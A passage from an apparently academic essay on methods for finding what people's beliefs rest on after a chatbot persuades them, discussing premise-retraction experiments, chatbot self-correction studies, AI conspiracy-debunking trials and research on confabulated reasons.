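But a chatbot that cites a nonexistent study seems less reliable, so Ruth may stop giving its confidence any weight. In that case her belief returns to 50%, whatever it was based on. The table also includes the textbook case, assuming the textbook halves her odds.

| What raised the belief to 67% | After the textbook rebuts it | After the retraction, if trust in the chatbot is unchanged | After the retraction, if the chatbot's confidence no longer counts |
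|---|---|---|---|
| The study alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The study and the confident manner equally | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| The confident manner alone | 50% | 67% | 50% |

Only the middle column of results distinguishes the three cases. Researchers therefore need a retraction that removes the study without damaging trust in the chatbot, or a way to measure that damage and adjust for it.

Even then, a group average would not show what each person's belief was based on. If half of the participants relied entirely on the study and half entirely on the chatbot's manner, the retraction would return the first half to 50% and leave the second at 67%. The average would be about 58%, almost the same as if everyone had relied equally on both. The calculation also assumes that the study and the manner contribute separately. If Ruth gave the study weight only because the chatbot sounded sure of it, and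 would have ignored the confidence without a study, she needed both. Losing the study would then return her to 50%, even though the confident manner had also mattered.

### Letting the chatbot correct itself

Having the chatbot retract its own claim may protect trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, built a sociable chatbot called Drew that chatted with people about food and hobbies, then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, people received a correction from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. The researchers recruited 120 people but, judging by the reported statistics, analysed 102.

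Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount in each group: 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 2.6 when the webpage did. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 after it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 after either of the other corrections. The gap in ratings of its expertise was nearly the same. Some participants said Drew's willingness to correct itself made it seem honest. One person in the expert group decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

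Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. Their results support only the claim that credibility is higher after a self-correction than after an outside correction. They did not measure trust before the correction or include a group that received no correction, so self-correction may have lowered trust less than outside correction did, left it unchanged, or raised it.

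Belief fell equally whether or not Drew's reputation suffered, but this is weak evidence that lost trust contributes little to the effect of a correction. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point or more between groups. The corrections also gave evidence against the belief itself, so they would have lowered belief in spinach whatever it rested on.

When a chatbot corrects itself, the result is harder to interpret because people have to take its word for the retraction. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew corrected itself (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation was close to zero for the other two corrections. Sen and Lee suggest that people who felt connected to Drew thought harder about its explanation, but these people may just have been more willing to believe whatever it told them. If so, a chatbot's retraction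 would work best on the people who trust it most, and researchers might mistake a large fall in belief caused by this trust for evidence that the belief relied on the argument.

### Retracting a premise or an aside

A better experiment would compare two retractions that should damage the chatbot's credibility equally, but only one would remove a premise of its argument. All participants would have the same short conversation, in which the chatbot argues for "smoother" using an invented figure for the bumps on a billiard ball. It would also mention in passing an invented figure for the temperature of the Earth's core. The two figures should be equally precise and surprising, and readers in a pilot study should find them equally memorable. Participants would then be randomly assigned to three equal groups. The chatbot would tell one group that it had made up the figure for the bumps and another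 that it had made up the temperature. The third group would hear no retraction.

Both retractions show that the chatbot invents numbers, but the core's temperature has no bearing on smoothness. Suppose the conversation raises belief from 50% to 67%, and belief then falls to 62.5% after the retraction about temperature and to 54% after the one about bumps. As odds, 67%, 62.5% and 54% are about 2, 1.67 and 1.17. Lost trust divides the odds by 2/1.67, or about 1.2. Losing the premise divides them by a further 1.67/1.17, or about 1.4, which is close to the square root of 2 in the earlier example.

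Unlike an ablation, this comparison could indicate whether people saw which figure the conclusion depended on. Someone who was merely impressed by precise figures should lose about as much confidence in the conclusion after either retraction. If belief falls further when the premise is retracted, that suggests people saw that the conclusion depended on it, which is close to what Ye's account of basing requires. They might have seen this only when the chatbot drew attention to the figure, though, so researchers should ask some participants before the retraction what the conclusion depends on.

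Ruth might also think the chatbot is withdrawing its answer when it says it invented the key figure, but not when it takes back a remark about the Earth's core. If she believed "smoother" purely on the chatbot's word, she would then give it up only after the figure was retracted, and the experiment would wrongly count her as relying on the argument. To check for this, the researchers could have the chatbot tell half of the people in each group that it still thinks the answer is "smoother", and tell the other half that it no longer has an opinion. People's answers should depend on that statement if they rely on the chatbot's word, and on whether the figure was retracted if they rely on the argument.

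The retraction should contain no new argument. The chatbot should say that it invented the figure and doesn't know the right one, without suggesting that real balls are smoother. Participants should then rate the premise as well as the conclusion, because the test works only if they believe the retraction.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) have already used ratings of this kind in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They treat a person's beliefs as a network in which a premise, such as that short-video feeds reduce attention span, affects a conclusion, such as that social media are making people stupid. In one part of the study, 76 people rated the conclusion and several related beliefs before and after a conversation with an AI. The researchers used the ratings to test a simulated listener and did not retract any premises, but the same measurements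 would provide a benchmark for the effect of a retraction.

For example, suppose Ruth says there is an 80% chance that the Earth is smoother if the chatbot's figure is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong. When she is 90% sure of the figure, her belief in "smoother" should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 76%.

If the retraction lowers her confidence in the figure to 20%, her belief should become

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 48%.

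Her own answers imply a fall of 28 points. If her belief falls by only 10, either something else is supporting it or the figure mattered less to her than she said. Answering these questions might itself make participants notice the connection, so the researchers should put them to only some of the participants.

### When the belief has other support

Independent support for a belief can hide its dependence on a premise. If Ruth already has good reasons for "smoother", she may begin the retraction stage at odds of 20 to 1, or 95%. If she then loses a premise that had multiplied her odds by √2, they fall to about 14 to 1, or 93%. Her rating falls by only 2 points, compared with 8 for someone who goes from 67% to 59%, although the premise had multiplied both people's odds by the same factor. Researchers should therefore compare odds as well as percentage points, and choose questions on which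 people start out unsure.

Two reasons may also overlap. Suppose the chatbot cites two studies of billiard balls that report the same thing. Either alone would have doubled Ruth's odds, but together they multiply her odds by only 2.2 because the second adds little to the first. If one is retracted, the other remains, and her odds fall only from 2.2 to 2 times their original value. This is overdetermination again, and the remedy is to include a group that is told both studies were retracted. If belief barely changes when either study is retracted but drops sharply when both are, people were relying on the pair.

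Conversations with an AI usually contain far more than two reasons. In the first conspiracy study, the AI made about 13 specific, checkable claims per conversation that were relevant to the participant's theory. If 13 claims had contributed equally to a doubling of the odds, each would have multiplied them by the thirteenth root of 2, or about 1.05. Retracting one would lower belief from 66.7% to about 65.5%. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect such a small change, and researchers who failed to find it might conclude that people ignore the content of arguments. A conversation built around one or two premises would be a much better test, though it would be less like the conversations that persuade people most.

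People may also find other support for a belief after the conversation. Ruth might reflect that oceans cover most of the planet, or remember how round the Earth looks in photographs. To test this, researchers could retract the premise immediately for some people and a week later for others. They would compare each group with people who hear no retraction at the same point, since beliefs may fade in the meantime. If the immediate retraction divided the odds by 1.4 and the later one by only 1.1, the most likely explanation would be that many people had first based their belief on the chatbot's figure and had since found other support. They might also have forgotten by then what the figure was for. Another group could spend a few minutes after the conversation writing down why "rougher" might be true. If the retraction affected their beliefs as much after a week as on the first day, this would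 suggest that reasons people find for themselves usually sustain a belief once its original basis is gone.

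## Asking people for their reasons

The experiments so far infer what a belief is based on from how it responds when researchers change something. Researchers can also ask people why they hold or changed a belief. The answers, or stated reasons, have a clear advantage over the other evidence because they concern the individual rather than the average of a group. But people can be sincerely mistaken about their reasons.

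### Ways of asking

An open question lets Ruth answer in her own words, without suggesting an answer to her. She might write that mountains are tiny compared with the planet. But a sentence or two leaves out a lot, especially what she takes for granted. Someone explaining that she got the time from a station clock would not add that she trusts the clock.

A list of possible reasons can include "the AI seemed to know the subject", which makes trust easier to admit. But people may also tick any reason that sounds sensible. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by including an argument the chatbot never gave. If 60% of participants tick a calculation the chatbot gave and 25% tick an equally plausible invented one, 60% is probably an overestimate of how many based their belief on the real calculation.

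Researchers can instead ask people to rate the chatbot's arguments, which makes thousands of conversations easy to compare. But a rating measures how good someone thinks an argument is, not whether their belief is based on it. Lehrer's lawyer would give the proof of his client's innocence the highest rating, even though only the tarot cards convinced him.

A hypothetical question, such as "Would you still believe this if the study were withdrawn?", comes closest to the dispositional account of basing. But to answer it, people must predict their own reactions, and what they say about a source can differ from how they treat it. At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation. Those whose chatbot had been wrong about the first four questions gave an average of 2.5 out of 7, although 61%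 of them had just followed it on the fifth. They had also just seen the correct answer to the fifth question, which gave some of them a new reason for distrust. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers. They thought the never-right chatbot had made false statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed the two about equally often.

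### What persuaded people said

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, and asked everyone else why the comments had not persuaded them. The first question assumes that the comments were persuasive. Someone who gave up a theory because the evidence looked weak once they wrote it out would still have to find something in the comments to mention. A few people whose ratings had fallen slightly did deny that the AI had persuaded them.

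The researchers sorted the answers into 15 overlapping categories, six of praise and nine of criticism, based on one author's reading of the answers and a list of themes from an AI model. GPT-4o then judged whether each category applied to each answer. It was not told which arm the person had been in, but it was told whether their belief had fallen, which might have made it more likely to classify a vague remark such as "it made sense" as praise for the AI's logic.

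According to the paper, persuaded participants "overwhelmingly" cited tailored facts, evidence and logic. We can work out roughly how many mentioned evidence or logic. Outside the No Facts arm, 34.5% of 1,061 people did so, or about 366. Of the people who gave an explanation, 584 had lowered their belief and 474 had not. Only 11.2% of the 474, or about 53 people, praised the AI for anything. So at least 366 − 53 = 313 of the mentions came from people whose belief had fallen, and at most all 366 did. The share of persuaded people who cited evidence or logic was therefore between

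313 / 584 ≈ 54% and 366 / 584 ≈ 63%.

That is a majority, but at least a third gave some other answer. Some of these people may have praised the AI's detail or tailoring, which had its own category.

The category for evidence and logic is also broad. It covers both someone who explains why the Apollo flag seemed to wave and someone who says only that the AI had a lot of facts. We would expect the second answer from a person who was impressed by the facts without following them. About 5% mentioned a particular argument, that so large a conspiracy would be impossible to hide. An answer like that is better evidence that the belief is based on the argument, because the person gives a consideration and not just a quality of the message.

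In the No Facts arm, only 5.2% of people cited evidence or logic, so participants rarely credited the AI with evidence it had not given. The low figure may partly reflect that fewer people in that arm were persuaded and had to say why. But this could explain the whole gap only if no more than about a tenth of the arm had lowered their rating. The researchers published 17 excerpts from this arm of 129 people, and these alone include 11 people who lowered their rating, so the true share was almost certainly higher. People seem to have described the AI's messages fairly accurately, regardless of how the messages affected their beliefs.

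Far fewer people mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But in three pooled experiments with 2,594 people, trust measured beforehand predicted persuasion. Each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with 2.1 more points of belief reduction (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2). The researchers did not assign trust at random, so trusting people may have been easier to persuade for some other reason. If trust did contribute, most of the people it affected didn't mention it. They may not have been mistaken, though. If Ruth trusted the chatbot only for its measurements, she would naturally mention the calculation.

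Jones and colleagues asked participants to give a reason with every updated answer, before showing them whether that answer was right. Their pre-registered tests used only the answers and confidence ratings, but reasons collected in this way could be unusually informative. Everyone was asked for them, including people who kept their original answer, and most of the questions depend on reasoning that a reader can check. For example, a participant who writes that Everest would be a twentieth of a millimetre high has taken in at least one step of the argument, while one who writes that the adviser seemed sure shows no sign of following it.

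### The people an average hides

In *Just the Facts*, 45% of the people who gave an explanation had not lowered their belief. Some complained that the AI gave no sources or ignored their points, and others said it was biased or that no machine deserved their trust. A few said the AI had agreed with them, although it had argued against their theory.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Participants' belief in their conspiracy theories fell substantially on average, but those most invested in their theories often pushed back against the chatbot. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Another told it to take a hike. Wardle and colleagues call this "negative anthropomorphism",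 meaning that people attribute human failings such as gullibility to the machine and use them to dismiss what it says.

They argue that researchers who don't measure how people see the chatbot may wrongly attribute its effect to its arguments. This is a fair concern about the change in belief within a single group, but less of a problem when comparing randomly assigned groups, which start with the same mix of views about AI. Those views could determine who is open to evidence, but they can't by themselves explain why an AI that gives evidence persuades more than one that doesn't.

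Some of the resistance also looks like a response to the argument. One participant was "not as quick to trust official government sources" as the chatbot was. This objection tries to undercut the evidence, so it shows closer attention to what the conclusion depends on than a quick concession would. Remarks like this have another advantage over survey answers, because people made them during the argument rather than when describing it later. But we can't tell from a handful of quotations how common each kind of resistance was, or whether the conversations strengthened anyone's belief, a possibility that Wardle and colleagues raise.

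### Reasons for choices that people never made

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to what caused their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about why people make such choices, and that these explanations are correct when the theory happens to be correct.

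Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students judge a job applicant from a file. They varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The two groups' answers agreed closely. Both groups were mostly wrong, except about which details affected judgments of the applicant's intelligence. So an accurate report doesn't prove that a person has looked inward, since an outsider might have guessed the same thing.

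Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some of their reasons could not have been the real ones. For example, one man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness.

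People can also give reasons for opinions they never expressed. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral questions and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after they had answered. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% clearly argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

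Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such mistakes last. They altered some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, people's attitudes had moved towards the positions they had wrongly accepted as their own. The shift was larger among those who also had to give arguments for these positions, and the researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people. Asking for reasons can therefore alter the belief researchers are studying, as writing an explanation seems to have done in the firefighter experiments.

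A persuaded person could confabulate in the same way. Suppose Ruth accepts "smoother" because the chatbot's compliment put her in an agreeable mood. When she explains why in the survey, she may sincerely cite the calculation, because it is on the screen and is a much better answer than her mood.

### What people can report

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to how Nisbett and Wilson had judged accuracy, because each participant experiences only one version of an experiment. The researchers could see the effect of position by comparing many shoppers, which no individual shopper could do. Similarly, Ruth can't compare how she responded with how she would have responded without the compliment.

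Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, keeping the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one they had preferred so far. Position would then have affected the choice only by determining which pair came last. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed at least as good as the others would have given her actual reason, and position would have been the wrong thing to ask her about.

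Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem. Their reports are less accurate when they have to reconstruct their thoughts later, or when researchers ask why they did something, which invites them to theorize. Careful questioning can improve even later reports. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs but first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen, the participants detected 80% of the swaps.

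These replies suggest that people can report some influences much better than others. Dividing the height of Everest by the diameter of the Earth is a conscious step, and Ruth can say whether she took it. She cannot observe a compliment affecting her willingness to agree. So her report that she followed the calculation is more credible than her report that nothing else influenced her.

Wardle and colleagues recommend having people think aloud and interviewing them about how they evaluated what the AI told them. A participant who says "so the mountains are thinner than a hair" while reading has shown that she is following the argument, whereas "it really knows its stuff" shows only that she thinks the AI is knowledgeable. Thinking aloud may make people more careful than usual, so some participants should have the conversation in silence to check that the persuasion effect is about the same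 size.

### Strong arguments or welcome ones

Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and asked participants to rate the strength of its arguments from 1 ("Extremely weak") to 5 ("Extremely strong"). The AI that argued for the theories got higher ratings, although its claims were less accurate. The table gives the results of the first study.

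| Measure | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy of claims (0 to 100) | 70 | 79 |

The gap in rated strength was similar in the second study.

People who heard the case for a theory may have rated the AI higher because they ended up agreeing with it more. Participants who heard the case against their theory started with an average belief of 55 out of 100 and fell to about 43, which is 7 points on the AI's side of the midpoint. If the other group also started at 55, it ended near 69, which is 19 points on its AI's side.

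Other experiments show that agreement can affect such judgements. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides thought the study that supported their own view was better conducted, even though the researchers varied which method produced which result. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when they showed students an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and believed that this had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their low opinion of him had made his accent irritating.

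However, the ratings in the conspiracy experiments may have been reasonable, since some of the invented evidence would have been strong if it were real. To test this, researchers could ask participants how likely each premise is to be true and how much it would support the conclusion if it were. They could also have people with no opinion on the theory rate the same arguments. If those people found the two sides equally strong, the gap in the original ratings would more likely be due to participants' agreement with one side.

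### How much an answer tells us

Someone who cites the argument may be confabulating, while someone who does not may have forgotten it, kept the answer short or thought it too obvious to mention. How much we learn from an answer therefore depends on how often people who did not rely on the argument cite it anyway. Suppose half of the persuaded people based their belief on the argument, and 80% of them cite it. If 50% of the others cite it too, the share of citers who really relied on it is

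(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%.

If only 10% of the others cite it, the share is 89%. Among people who do not cite it, 29% relied on it in the first case and 18% in the second. These percentages are invented. The most important one, the rate at which other people cite the argument, is also the hardest to measure.

A person's answer is better evidence of what her belief is based on under accounts that tie basing to the reasons she would offer. Someone who defends a reversed survey answer with an argument she has just thought of is wrong about why she ticked the box. But if she would sincerely offer that argument from now on, it is the basis of her present view on such an account. This could also be true on a causal account if the argument now sustains the view, as it may have done for some of the people whose attitudes were still different a week later.

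Researchers should therefore ask "What changed your mind?" separately from "Why do you think so now?" The question in *Just the Facts* was closer to the first, so the answers are not direct evidence of what people's beliefs were based on by then.

Stated reasons can also help show whether someone meets Ye's condition that the person must believe the reason supports the belief. Ruth can show that she meets it by explaining why Everest's height has to be compared with the bumps on a ball. If she remembers only that there were a lot of figures, she probably does not meet it. But even a perfect explanation would not show that the calculation affected her belief.

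### Testing the answers

Researchers can begin by comparing each stated reason with the transcript. If Ruth cites a fact that the chatbot never mentioned, she either supplied it herself or misremembered the conversation. If she had already given the reason in her first message, she did not get it from the chatbot, although the chatbot may have convinced her that it was a good one.

Experimenters should also find out what reasons people give without having seen the argument. A comparison group could chat about something else and then give the best reason they can think of for "smoother". Suppose 50% of persuaded participants say that mountains are tiny compared with the Earth, and so do 20% of the comparison group. By the same calculation as for the hints, at least (50 − 20)/50, or 60%, of the persuaded people who gave this reason would not have come up with it in the comparison group. If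 the two percentages were equal, the reason might just be what anyone says when asked to defend the answer. People could still have based their belief on it, but their saying so would be poor evidence that they did.

The most demanding test is whether a stated reason predicts what would weaken the belief. The chatbot could give Ruth two invented pieces of evidence for "smoother": a figure for the bumps on a billiard ball and a report that a museum's accurate scale model of the Earth was smoother than a ball. She would say which mattered more to her. The chatbot would then retract one at random, as in the experiment with the retracted premise.

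| Evidence the person names | Fall in belief if the figure is retracted | Fall in belief if the model is retracted |
|---|---|---|
| The figure for the bumps | 14 points | 6 points |
| The scale model | 5 points | 13 points |

In these invented results, belief falls by 8 points more when people lose the evidence they named, so their answers contain information about what the belief depends on. If belief had fallen equally in every cell, the answers would have failed the test. Comparing the two retractions within each row also controls for the possibility that people who name the figure are more willing to change their minds.

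Naming a reason might make people feel committed to it and so create the pattern. To check, researchers could avoid asking some participants for their reasons and instead judge from their messages to the chatbot which piece of evidence they had responded to, without knowing which piece the chatbot later retracted. If these judgements predicted the falls in belief as well as other participants' stated reasons did, asking for reasons could not have caused the pattern.

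Some people's belief might not fall after either retraction alone, so a third group should have both pieces of evidence retracted, as in the example of the two overlapping studies. If belief hardly falls even then, it probably rests on something people did not name, such as the chatbot's confident manner or a reason of their own.
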